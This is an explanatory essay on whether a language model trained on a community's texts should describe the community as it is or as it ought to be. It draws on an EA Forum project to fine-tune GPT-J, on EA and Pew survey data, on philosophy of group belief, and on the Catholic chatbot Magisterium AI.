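# Descriptive and normative language models of a community: modelling a movement as it is or as it ought to be

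## The question and the project that raised it

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. With enough text from one community (a church, a political party, an online forum), a developer can get a model to answer questions roughly as a member would, or to write the kind of text members write. The developer has to choose whether the model will be descriptive or normative. A descriptive model reproduces what the community's members believe, value and say at a given time, including their disagreements. A normative model represents what those members ought to believe or value, by a standard the developer has to name.

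The question of whether to model a community as it is or as it ought to be came up in June 2022 on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the best ways of helping others. A user called JoyOptimizer planned to train GPT-J, an openly available language model, on the movement's writings, and asked which texts to use and in what proportions. Most people answered with links and book titles. A few raised the question of the model's purpose, and JoyOptimizer told one of them that the goal was "a descriptive model of the EA community, not a normative one". JoyOptimizer added that aligning an AI with values and principles might make an interesting project, but a different one.

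This was a small thread about an unfunded project, and the builder was, by their own account, new to the movement. It is still a good place to start, because its participants came across the distinction while trying to get something built, and because the builder's list of goals does not quite fit the answer they gave.

### Effective altruism in brief

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. It separately defines the effective altruism community as people around the world who make helping others in this way a significant part of their lives. *Effective altruism in depth* similarly describes both a research field that looks for the most pressing problems and a practical movement that applies the findings. Both texts are based on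 the claim that attempts to do good differ enormously in what they achieve, with some charities helping 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources.

In practice, members give money to charities that fight global poverty, choose careers for the good they can do in them, work on animal welfare, and worry about risks to future generations. The movement also has declared principles, meaning statements of what the community stands for that appear in founding texts or come from official bodies or leaders. *One movement, many journeys*, on the movement's official site, lists scope sensitivity (prefer the action that benefits more lives), impartiality (give no extra weight to people because they are similar to you or live nearby) and a "scout mindset" (try to find out what is true rather than defend what you already think). *Four values at the heart of effective altruism*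 (2022), published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses some of the same ideas under the headings of prioritisation and impartial altruism.

Effective altruism is both a set of ideas and a group of people, and effective altruists expect the two to diverge. Another introductory text, also called *What is effective altruism?*, lists some of the organisations that were then putting the ideas into practice and describes their activities as "just our current best guesses", which members would abandon if good evidence or argument favoured something else. So a loyal member can believe that most other members are wrong about what to do, and can argue this from principles they all share. Members therefore already distinguish the community as it is from the community as it ought to be, and a model-builder does not have to introduce the distinction.

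Suppose someone asks both kinds of model, "I have $1,000 to give away this year. Is it all right to give some of it to the hospice that looked after my father?" A descriptive model should return the answers that members would give, in roughly the same proportions. If, say, 40 in 100 members would say yes, then about 40 in 100 answers should be yes. The normative model should return whatever follows from its standard. With impartiality as worded in *One movement, many journeys*, the answer is probably no, at least for money that the donor means to do as much good as possible. But 80,000 Hours, under the heading of impartial altruism, allows that some special concern is "reasonable and good", so a model built from that text could answer yes. Two official statements of what looks like one principle can therefore support different answers, which is why the definition of a normative model requires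 naming the standard.

### Base models, fine-tuning and post-training

GPT-J is a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text. According to its documentation page, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, it was trained on the Pile, a large curated dataset that EleutherAI also created. JoyOptimizer preferred it to OpenAI's better-known GPT-3 because they believed that about a third of GPT-J's training text was academic, while GPT-3's came largely from a crawl of the web, where people tend to write for attention.

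A base model has no settled outlook. It will continue a sermon as a sermon and an atheist's blog post as an atheist's blog post, because those are the likely continuations. EleutherAI warns that it is hard to predict how GPT-J will respond to a particular prompt, and recommends that a person filter its output before releasing it. Someone who wants answers from one community has to narrow the model to that community's outlook.

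Fine-tuning is the usual way to do this. The developer takes an existing model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The training task can stay the same (predict the next word), but the model's internal numbers shift so that text resembling the chosen set becomes more probable. The model mostly keeps what it learned earlier, and the new training can also affect what it writes about subjects the chosen texts never mention. For example, JoyOptimizer had fine-tuned another model, OpenAI's davinci, to produce self-deprecating humour in the manner of a Twitter account, using a dataset that did not mention effective altruism. Given the opening words "effective altruism is", the model produced completions such as "rich kid hobbyism pretending to be a moral imperative". JoyOptimizer reported that the completions were always critical, and was surprised and worried by this.

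This is an anecdote with three outputs and no comparison with the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the scorn came from the jokes and how much was already in davinci. It does illustrate a confusion to avoid, between a model that produces opinions about effective altruism and a model of what effective altruists think. A model's fluency on the subject is no evidence that it represents their views.

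Post-training covers the stages after text prediction in which developers train a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people approve of. *ChatGPT is awesome and scary* describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses and further training makes the favoured kind more likely. OpenAI had used the same methods for an earlier model, InstructGPT, which began as GPT-3. This stage matters for a model of a community because, while fine-tuning on members' writings moves the model towards the members, training on approval moves it towards the people who judged its responses, and they may never have met a member.

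JoyOptimizer thought that getting principles deep into a model would take more sophisticated techniques than the ones they had planned, probably applied after fine-tuning. This roughly implies that imitating a community's texts produces a descriptive model, and that a normative model needs something more. That is a sensible first approximation, but it leaves out the choice of texts. A builder who fine-tunes only on the writings they admire has already idealised the community, without any sophisticated technique.

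### Three goals, one of them normative

According to the original post, the model should "accurately reflect how the EA community thinks" and represent texts widely read in the community, and its training should help it "think well".

Reflecting how the community thinks is a descriptive aim. If the model's answer differs from the members' answers, the model is wrong, however good its answer is. Representing widely read texts is also descriptive, but a model could do this accurately and still misreport what members think, because people read plenty that they disagree with, including the work of critics. They also read introductions written for newcomers, and one respondent pointed out that much of the movement's introductory material exists to get people thinking rather than to set out principles or answers.

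Thinking well is a different kind of goal, because a survey of members couldn't show whether the model had achieved it. The builder needs a standard of good thinking, such as validity or calibration (being right about as often as one's confidence implies), and that standard applies to the members as much as to the model. If members habitually treat rough estimates in forum posts as firmer than their authors intended, a model that accurately reflects the community will repeat the mistake, which a model that thinks well would avoid. The two goals conflict here, and the list of goals doesn't indicate which should take priority.

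On a more charitable reading, "think well" may have meant only general competence. A model that cannot follow an argument cannot reproduce the views of people who argue for a living, and GPT-J was chosen for its supposed strength in logic and mathematics. Thinking well would then be a means to accurate description, and the tension would disappear as long as the members reason better than the model. Where they reason worse, someone has to decide whether the model should use its extra competence to imitate their mistakes or to correct them.

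The builder's comments on recommended texts suggest that they had not decided which kind of model to build. When someone suggested the publications of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, JoyOptimizer asked how influential they were in the community, which is what someone building a descriptive model should ask. They welcomed another recommendation because it would make the model "more generally coherent". That is a reason to include a text only if the builder wants coherence for its own sake or if the community is coherent, and nobody in the thread had shown that it was.

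### What the respondents asked for

The longest reply opened with a warning that what some effective altruists think "does not need to be the ultimate most good". Its writer wanted the training to develop ideas from the movement's fundamental principles rather than reproduce specific ones, such as distributing bednets (mosquito nets that protect sleepers from malaria). This is a decent argument, because if the movement's present activities are only best guesses, a model that has learned just those will go out of date, while one that has learned the principles might make the next guess. JoyOptimizer made the statement about a descriptive model in response to this reply.

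The builder also answered it by saying they believed a model like GPT-3 could do more than memorise particular objectives such as malaria nets. If so, the respondent had conflated the distinction between principles and specific ideas with the distinction between ideal and actual views. Members have principles, which they apply in characteristic ways and sometimes fail to apply, and a descriptive model can aim to capture all of that. A normative model follows the principles even where the members don't.

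The same respondent also raised a difficulty with describing the movement. Members who work on hen welfare and members who work on AI safety may think quite differently, and no member has a considered view on every topic. The model would therefore have to represent the thinking of the community as a whole rather than that of a typical member. The reply included a formula for weighting forum posts by their votes, with a discount for votes cast out of fear or bias. That discount would have introduced a normative correction into the data for a model that its builder called descriptive.

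Another respondent said the recommendations depended on the aim, "superficial vs idealized modelling", and proposed foundational academic works for the second: Peter Singer's books, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and Henry Sidgwick's nineteenth-century *Methods of Ethics*. It was useful to ask for this clarification, but the terms are misleading because the opposite of an idealised model need not be superficial. A descriptive model could capture which arguments move members, where they hesitate and what they would be embarrassed to say aloud, while an idealised one could do little more than recite three principles. The word "idealized" also covers several quite different targets, from the members' own views with the errors removed to the doctrines of philosophers whom many members have presumably never read. JoyOptimizer found an ethics book worth considering, asked how its ideas related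 to effective altruism, and set such sources aside as useful for future projects on AI alignment.

A third person thought the discussion should have started with what output the builder wanted and how to measure it, rather than with the choice of inputs. Nobody knew whether a batch of text from one of the movement's organisations would shift the model more or less than an equal batch from another, so setting the percentage of text from each would not determine the model's output. The respondent admitted that any measure beyond a trivial one would be very hard to devise, and wondered whether the builder was working on the inputs to avoid that difficulty.

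This is probably the most useful of the replies, because it applies to either aim and forces a choice between them. Specifying the desired output requires deciding what would count as a wrong answer. For a descriptive model, that is an answer that misreports the members, while for a normative model it is one that departs from the standard, even if every member would have given it. JoyOptimizer later moved in this direction by asking the forum for test prompts to track and guide successive versions, but prompts don't include the correct answers, and JoyOptimizer did not specify in the request who would supply them.

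### What became of the project

Sixteen days after the original question, a post on how to become more "agentic" (roughly, readier to take the initiative) appeared on the forum, with GPT-EA-Forum-v1 named in the title as its author. JoyOptimizer had trained this first version through a third-party service. They planned to train a second version on more posts and on comments, and to build another model, GPT-EA, on GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model whose weights they could download and keep. When asked about the project's purpose, they said one goal was to make effective altruism easier to understand through an interactive model.

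That goal does not resolve the original ambiguity. Someone who wants to understand effective altruism may want to know what its ideas imply or what the people in it are like, and only the second requires a descriptive model.

Readers of the machine-written post mostly worried about bots on forums. One was impressed by the model's performance but listed among the risks that it would write content similar to what the forum already had "rather than advancing EA philosophy", and that this content would probably be less well reasoned. Poor reasoning is a fair complaint about either a descriptive or a normative model, as long as the forum's members reason better than the model does. The complaint about similarity is odder, because a descriptive model of the forum is meant to produce what the forum would have produced anyway.

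## What it means to describe a community

GPT-EA-Forum-v1 produced a forum post, whereas JoyOptimizer had said they wanted a model that reflects how the community thinks. Either could count as modelling the community as it is, so a builder who chooses a descriptive model still has to decide what it should describe. It could describe at least four things: the typical member, the full spread of members' views, the position the group takes as a body, or the text the group produces. The right answer to a question may differ depending on which of these the model describes.

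### Four targets

To model the typical member, the builder chooses what counts as typical, such as the average or most common answer, and the model gives that answer every time. This works where members mostly agree, but where they don't, the model can give an answer that few members would give.

A community's average opinion can differ from what most of its members think, as effective altruists' views on climate change show. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs a survey of effective altruists, most recently in 2024, in which respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale from no resources at all to top priority. The average rating for climate change was near the middle option, "significant resources", but Ballan points out in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that opinion was polarised. About 35% of respondents rated it a top or near-top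 priority and 38% thought it should get only some resources or none, which leaves roughly 27% for the middle option. A model of the average member would therefore give an answer that about three-quarters of respondents did not choose.

The full spread of views is the share of members who hold each view, along with which views go together. A model can represent it by stating the shares, or by varying its answers in proportion to them. This keeps information that an average loses. Respondents rated biosecurity (preventing pandemics and the misuse of biology) slightly higher on average than animal welfare, but more of them made animal welfare their top priority, 21% against 15%. Animal welfare has more strong supporters than biosecurity, but also more doubters.

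A group's official position is what a synod, party conference or board has adopted on its behalf. Anyone can look up the Catholic position on mortal sin in the catechism without asking any Catholics, and a poll of Catholics might give a different answer. An official position is harder to identify for effective altruism, because its organisations publish principles but it has nothing like a synod that could settle by vote how much climate change matters.

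The last target is the text. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every language model describes a "variety of language", whether or not its builder had one in mind. They define a variety as a population of texts identified by who produced them, in what social setting, and when. The training data is a sample from that population, and can be a bad one. By this account, a model fine-tuned on the EA Forum describes what forum users wrote, in the register of forum posts, during the years the dataset covers.

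This seems right as an account of what training on text achieves, and it means that a builder who doesn't choose a target will model the community's text by default. To infer from that text what members think, the builder has to make two further assumptions, neither of which is safe. The first is that the people who write are like the people who don't, and the second is that they write what they think.

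### Beliefs, values, statements and behaviour

The donor who wondered about giving to the hospice that looked after their father might believe that malaria nets would save more lives for the same money, value all lives equally, say both things on the forum, and still give to the hospice. The donor's beliefs (what they take to be true), values (what they take to matter), stated opinions and behaviour are separate facts, and a descriptive model could report any one of them correctly and misreport the rest.

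Builders mostly have access to statements, and even data that seems to record behaviour often consists of statements about it. In the 2024 survey, 25.5% of respondents gave their diet as vegan and 20.3% as vegetarian, but nobody verified their answers. Answers also depend on how people interpret the question. When *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) announced the survey, a reader objected that the item on mental health could refer either to mental illness as a global problem or to looking after the movement's own members. Someone who strongly favoured the second might give a high rating that analysts would read as support for the first. Sleegers agreed to add a clarification, which a builder who trains on forum posts can't do.

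A description of a community should include its members' views about what people ought to do. "Members think that one ought to donate" is a factual claim, which a survey of members could show to be false, but no such survey could refute the moral claim that one ought to donate. A descriptive model should get the factual claim right, and it can do so without endorsing or rejecting the moral one.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguishes between two kinds of social norm. A descriptive norm is what people in a group typically do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Most members of a church might skip the midweek service, and most might also think that they should attend. Both are facts about the church, and a descriptive model that leaves out the second describes it poorly, because the injunctive norm explains why members make excuses for skipping the service.

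Injunctive norms belong in a descriptive model, although the similar wording can suggest that they belong in a normative one. Suppose the church's declared principles don't mention the midweek service and its founder thought such services a distraction. The injunctive norm is still that members should attend, and the descriptive model should include it. A normative model built on the founder's writings would generate advice to stay at home.

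Nobody can tell from the grammar of a model's output whether the model is descriptive or normative. Both kinds can produce the sentence "You should give more to charity", and they differ only in what would make that sentence an error.

### Who counts as a member

A description of members' views needs a target population, the people whose views the model is supposed to represent. For the 2024 survey, Sleegers and Moss invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was at all engaged with the community, "however loosely". About 1,850 people answered the questions on causes. Respondents also rated their own engagement on a five-point scale, and the analysts counted the top two points as high engagement and the other three as low.

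One question was how the movement should divide its resources. According to Ballan, respondents on average gave 36.6% to near-term human causes, such as global health and poverty, and 35.0% to longtermist causes, which are aimed at the long-run future and here include global catastrophic risks. They gave 24.3% to near-term animal causes and 10.0% to anything else. (These add up to more than 100% because the analysts averaged each category over only the respondents who filled it in.) The averages for the two largest categories are close, but they combine two groups with opposite preferences.

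| Respondents | Longtermist causes | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| High engagement | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Low engagement | 29.7% | 45.8% |

If the target population is everyone who answered, near-term human causes are slightly ahead, but among the highly engaged alone, longtermist causes lead by more than nine points. The two rows differ because the builder has changed who counts as part of the movement, not because anyone has changed their mind.

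The near-tie partly reflects who answered the survey. The averages imply that a little under three-fifths of respondents were highly engaged. The survey's analysts suspect that less engaged people are less likely to take part, and they say that nobody knows the true composition of the community. If only a third of the whole community were highly engaged, weighting the two groups accordingly would give about 40% for near-term human causes and 33% for longtermist ones, widening the gap from under two points to more than seven. The one-third figure is illustrative, but anyone building a model of the community has to assume some proportion, and using the survey's averages unadjusted means assuming about three-fifths.

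There is no neutral way to decide who counts as part of a community. Someone who wants to predict which projects the movement will start should probably give most weight to the highly engaged, who are more likely to start them, but someone who wants to know how a typical sympathiser would react to a new proposal should not. Training on forum posts selects a third population, the people who write them, and in practice gives the most weight to those who write the most.

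Counting people as members only if they accept the movement's declared principles would spoil the description. The model would then show that members accept those principles, which is true by definition. The more a builder is inclined to say that people with certain views aren't really effective altruists, the closer the description comes to an ideal.

The date matters as well as the boundary. In 2015, when the survey first covered causes, global health and poverty was clearly the top one. In 2024 it shared that place with risks from AI, and Ballan reports that only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since they were first included. A model trained on all the years together would describe a mixture that may never have existed at any one time. Even new survey data is a little out of date. Rethink Priorities published the results on causes in December 2025, a year after the survey opened,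 according to the list of posts on Moss's forum profile.

### What it is for a group to believe something

The typical member's views and the spread of views among members are both facts about individuals. Philosophers disagree about whether the position of the group as a body is also a fact about individuals.

Summative accounts make a group's belief depend on the beliefs of its members. In the simplest version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* defends a summative view but shows how hard it is to state one. British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52% to 48%. Some people would accept the headline "Brits believe the UK should leave" and others would think 52% too few, even if they agreed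 on every fact about the vote. Broncano-Berrocal's first formulation therefore uses a deliberately vague threshold, a "significant percentage" of members.

A description of a community also depends on whose beliefs count. In some groups, only certain people, the operative members, have the authority to decide what the group thinks, and their opinions may not have equal weight. In an example of Broncano-Berrocal's, a group has ten operative members, and its rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. Two experts believe a claim and eight non-experts reject it. The claim wins by ten points to eight, so it becomes the group's opinion although most of the operative members think it false. A descriptive model that followed the majority would be wrong by the group's own rules. Anyone who weights a community's texts by votes or by the author's standing is making a similar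 decision about whose opinions count, usually without such a rule to justify it.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejected the summative approach in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). She argued that joint acceptance better fits what we ordinarily mean when we say that a group believes something. Roughly, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to letting it stand as the group's view, whether or not they each believe it. For example, three committee members who each wanted a different candidate can agree that the committee considers a fourth the best. A member who then tells outsiders that the committee prefers someone else is misrepresenting it. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) describes Gilbert's account as giving groups "a mind of their own".

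The main dispute is whether a group can believe something that none of its members believes. Gilbert's side thinks it can, and summativists deny it. Rejectionists, as Broncano-Berrocal calls them, think groups don't have beliefs and only accept propositions as a matter of policy.

A model-builder doesn't have to settle this, because on each view they need to find out what sort of group they are modelling. The philosopher Christian List distinguishes three kinds of group belief. Aggregate beliefs are statistical summaries of what individuals think. Common beliefs are those that all members hold and are aware of sharing. Corporate beliefs belong to organised groups that can act. The Centre for Effective Altruism can have corporate beliefs, and its published statements are good evidence of them. The movement as a whole looks much more like a population with aggregate beliefs. A model that presents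 an organisation's statement as what effective altruists think is therefore presenting a corporate belief as an aggregate one.

### When majorities contradict each other

Suppose the builder wants the model to give a single answer to each question, the one most members would give. The resulting set of views can be incoherent, even though this seems like the most straightforward way to describe the community.

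In this example, three members consider three claims. The first, p, is that shrimp can feel pain. The second, q, is that the movement should pay for shrimp welfare. The third, "if p then q", is that the movement should pay for shrimp welfare if shrimp can feel pain.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

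Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold consistent views. Ana thinks that shrimp feel pain and that, if they do, money should be spent on helping them. Ben agrees that shrimp feel pain but thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Chloe would pay if shrimp felt pain, but she thinks they don't. Most of the three therefore think that shrimp feel pain, and most think that the money should be spent if they do, but most also reject spending it. A model that reproduces the majority view on every question will contradict itself.

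List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They took it from legal scholars who had noticed that a court of three judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it counts votes on the verdict or on the issues that determine it. In another of their examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group reasoned from the majority's view on each condition, it would conclude that they should give up the pay rise, which none of them supports.

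List and Pettit also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No systematic procedure that meets certain undemanding conditions can always turn consistent individual judgments into a consistent collective set. A group has to give up some responsiveness to its members or risk being irrational.

The builder could make the model's claims about shrimp consistent by accepting q, which follows from the other two claims, but that overrides Ben and Chloe. Dropping p or the conditional would also override two people out of three, so the votes don't favour any of the repairs. To choose one, the builder needs a reason to think that consistency matters more than reporting the majority, and another reason to protect some claims rather than others. Both are claims about what the group ought to think, so repairing the inconsistency is a normative step, even if a small one.

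The inconsistency arguably comes from requiring one answer for the whole group. "Two members accept p, two accept the conditional, and one accepts q" is consistent, and a model of the full spread of views can report it. This is a good reason to make the spread the target, but the spread has to include combinations of views as well as answers to single questions. A model might answer each of the three questions in the right proportions but independently of its other answers. It would then answer yes, yes and no, which is the majority's contradiction, with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's sets of answers would each come up only about 15% of the time. The model would match the members' proportions on every question, but more than half the time it would give a set of answers that no member would give. To avoid this, it would have to answer as Ana, Ben or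 Chloe throughout a conversation.

That option isn't open to a group that must act as one. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Any organisation that publishes its positions over several years can face the same difficulty, and so can a model trained on all those positions.

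### What members think and what they say

The remaining assumption was that people write what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. A junior employee who praises the director's favourite project, but would say in private that it should be closed, is falsifying a preference. The employee's written praise sounds sincere but is not evidence of their opinion.

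Pluralistic ignorance is a related situation in which most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. Silence alone can sustain it. If 70 out of 100 members doubt that the far future should dominate the movement's priorities, and each doubter assumes the doubts are unusual and keeps quiet, the forum will consist mostly of posts by the other 30. An anonymous survey might reveal the doubts, but members asked what most members think will describe the views they see on the forum. A descriptive model could be accurate about private opinion, public opinion or what members believe the general opinion to be. In this example, a model that matched private opinion would not match either of the others.

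Accounts of group belief differ on what counts as the group's view. On the simple summative account, a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Gilbert's arguments against this account, in which everyone in a philosophy department believes that eating meat is immoral but nobody dares to say so. The simple account implies that the department believes it, which seems wrong. The philosopher Mohammad Shokri would also say that the department doesn't hold the belief if its members don't know that they agree. On his account, a group holds a view only if a large enough majority hold it, on grounds connected with the group, and also believe that most of the group holds it.

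Private opinion usually seems the better target for learning what members think, and public opinion for predicting what they will post. But a model trained on public text learns public opinion, and more public text won't show how far that is from private opinion. The size of the gap among effective altruists is unknown. The movement prizes open disagreement, which should narrow the gap, but some members depend on the movement for jobs and grants, which could widen it. Anonymous surveys help measure the gap, as long as respondents trust the anonymity and people with unpopular views haven't already left.

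A model that did capture private opinion might seem wrong to members, because its output would contradict what they had heard each other say. It might also change what they say. Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In his account, people become more willing to voice their doubts when they learn that others share them. If the 70 doubters read an accurate description of themselves, the opinions posted on the forum might be quite different a month later.

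## What an idealised version of a community could be

The 70 quiet doubters might write differently if they learned that most members agreed with them. A builder could go further and ask what members would think if they had all the relevant facts and years to argue about them. The answer would describe one idealised version of the community. Other versions are possible and can contradict each other, so a builder who has decided on a normative model still has to choose which version to model.

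### Four standards

The community's declared principles are the easiest standard to look up. The builder collects the founding texts and official statements, works out what they imply, and treats any answer that departs from them as an error. Members' opinions count only where these texts give them authority.

Reflective views are the views members would hold after more information, argument and thought. This standard starts from the members rather than the documents, and it can lead to any conclusion, including that the declared principles should be rejected.

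A builder can also ask which views best serve the group's own aims. This is internal criticism, in which the critic accepts the group's aims and objects only to beliefs and policies that get in the way. For example, someone can tell a homelessness charity that its shelters don't reduce homelessness without questioning whether homelessness matters. But "best serve" is ambiguous. The charity might raise more money if its staff overestimated how well the shelters work, so in one sense the overestimate best serves its aim. A builder who doesn't want the model to spread useful falsehoods should define the best views as the conclusions that follow from the group's aims together with accurate facts.

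Finally, a model could be built to express what is right, whatever the group thinks. The builder would take the questions and perhaps the vocabulary from the community, but would take the answers from the moral theory they believe to be true. Such a model of a segregationist club would condemn segregation, even if the club's charter, its aims and its members' considered opinions all supported it.

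In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel makes similar distinctions for AI systems in general. He lists six things that an AI acting for one person could be aligned with. Most of them have a rough counterpart in a model of a community.

| Gabriel's goal | What the AI does | Counterpart in a model of a community |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Declared principles, read literally |
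| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | Declared principles, read for their purpose |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | A descriptive model of members' behaviour |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Reflective views |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | None |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Declared principles, or members' current moral beliefs |

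The last row concerns aligning an AI with values. Gabriel argues that in practice developers can only align it with some set of beliefs about value, not with what is right regardless of what anyone thinks. If those are the beliefs a society holds now, then a model aligned with them is a descriptive model of the society's moral opinions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice, and instead defines values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. A builder could ask members about these criteria, but their answers would still be facts about the members.

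Well-being has no counterpart for a community because a group's aims can conflict with its members' interests. Effective altruists, for example, aim to give money away, but many would be more comfortable keeping it.

Gabriel's discussion of informed preferences also shows why reflective views can differ from what is right. To identify what someone would want if informed, we have to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences we observe, and even a perfect correction can leave terrible preferences in place. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that someone can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any end, including harming others. The members of the segregationist club might therefore learn every relevant fact and remain segregationists.

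People's current preferences are still useful evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values without being the target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that people have fitted to their circumstances, as when someone with few opportunities stops wanting more. Giving members the facts may not undo such a preference, so it may not be enough to reveal their reflective views.

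### Catholics and contraception

The Catholic Church's teaching on contraception is a good test of the four standards, because the Church has put it in writing and most American Catholics disagree with it. The Church objects to methods that stop sex from resulting in conception, such as condoms, the pill and sterilisation, but it allows married couples to space their children by abstaining during fertile periods.

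Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports a survey of 1,787 US Catholics in February 2025, in which 84% thought the church should allow Catholics to use birth control. Support was 90% among those who attend Mass less than weekly and 72% among those who attend at least weekly. The published questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025) shows 15% against, and a similar split of 83% to 15% in 2024. A descriptive model of US Catholics should reflect this majority view of what the church should allow, but some respondents may think contraception is wrong and still want the church to leave it to conscience.

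A model of the Catholic Church's declared principles should give the opposite answer on contraception to the one most Catholics give. Pope Paul VI restated the Church's ban in the 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, so the model's builder only has to find the text and represent it correctly, including the exception for natural methods.

Reflective views are much harder to identify. Among weekly Mass-goers, 53% told Pew that the church should stick to its traditional teachings even if that makes it smaller, and 72% favoured allowing birth control, so at least 25% said both. The two answers are compatible if someone doesn't count the ban on birth control among the teachings worth keeping. But some of these people would presumably revise one answer if they saw the two side by side, and the percentages don't show which.

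A papal commission that studied birth control for several years in the 1960s provides some historical evidence from a much smaller group. Most of its members came to favour relaxing the ban, but Paul VI upheld it. Someone who wants the model to express reflective views could treat the commission as a sample of what informed Catholics conclude, though its membership was hardly representative. Someone who wants the model to express declared principles should ignore the commission, because only the pope had the authority to decide.

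Internal criticism requires the builder to name the Church's aim. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs a company that makes Catholic software, describes one that many Catholics would accept, "to bring souls to the truth of Jesus Christ and His Holy Church". A critic could use this aim to argue for relaxing the ban if it keeps people away from the Church. A defender could reply that a church that gives up part of the truth to keep its members no longer brings them to the truth. Naming the aim therefore doesn't settle whether to relax the ban. Members also disagree about how much the Church's size matters. Overall, 60% of Pew's respondents preferred a more inclusive church even if it changes some teachings, and 37% preferred the traditional teachings even if the church shrinks.

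If the standard is what is right whatever the group thinks, the model's answers depend on its builder's moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on well-being, would probably approve of contraception. A faithful Catholic might expect a model of what is right to give the same answers as a model of declared principles, because the Church regards its teaching as true, not just official. The two models would still be different. If a future pope lifted the ban on contraception, the model of declared principles would have to change at once, while the model of what is right would change only if its builder thought the pope was correct.

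### Magisterium AI

Sanders's company, Longbeard, sells Magisterium AI, a product that comes close to a model of declared principles. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) describes it as a compound system, which combines several AI technologies with a large database of Catholic texts. The database grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025. In its App Store listing, Longbeard now gives a figure of more than 28,000 and advertises "full alignment with Church teaching", but it doesn't claim to tell users what Catholics think.

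*In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025), a reply to a critic of the product, claims that the product's fidelity to Church teaching "far exceeds the average layperson" and that of many clergy. Sanders offers no measurements and has an obvious interest in the claim. Greater fidelity than the average layperson's is what a normative model should aim for, but it would be a defect in a descriptive model of Catholics.

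Church documents don't cover every question, however, and the database also contains other material. *Catholic chat bot*, on the website of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, reports that in 2024 the database held more than 5,700 documents of the magisterium (the Church's teaching authority) and over 2,300 theological and philosophical works, so nearly three in ten texts were not official teaching. A columnist in the National Catholic Reporter complained that the product mixes official documents with opinions from particular journals, and that it treats the question of ordaining women deacons as closed when it is still open.

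If the columnist is right, the product fails by its own standard here, because a faithful model of declared principles should report when the official body hasn't decided. The fault would be just as serious if the extra articles had favoured women deacons, as 68% of Pew's respondents do, because the builder would still have presented some Catholics' opinion as the Church's. Sanders at least doesn't claim official standing for the answers. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* quotes Sanders as saying "The AI is not the Magisterium", and explains that the name refers to the library.

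### Effective altruism under the same standards

Effective altruism has no official teaching authority, but William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, proposed a careful definition in "The Definition of Effective Altruism" (2019). Like the movement's introductory texts, it combines finding out how to do the most good with acting on the findings. MacAskill specifies that the research is about how best to use a given amount of resources, and he tentatively takes "the good" to mean well-being, counting everyone's equally. The definition is non-normative in that it includes no claim about how much anyone ought to give.

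The donor in the earlier example wonders whether it is all right to give to their father's hospice. A model using MacAskill's definition as its standard could answer that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. It would have no basis for answering whether the gift is all right, because the definition doesn't forbid or require any donation. The movement's official lists of principles seemed to support both a no and a yes, but the definition adds the possibility that the question falls outside effective altruism.

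MacAskill wanted the definition to fit what people in the movement do and how its leaders understand it, and also to be publicly useful. So even this text, which looks like an ideal to hold members to, partly describes them.

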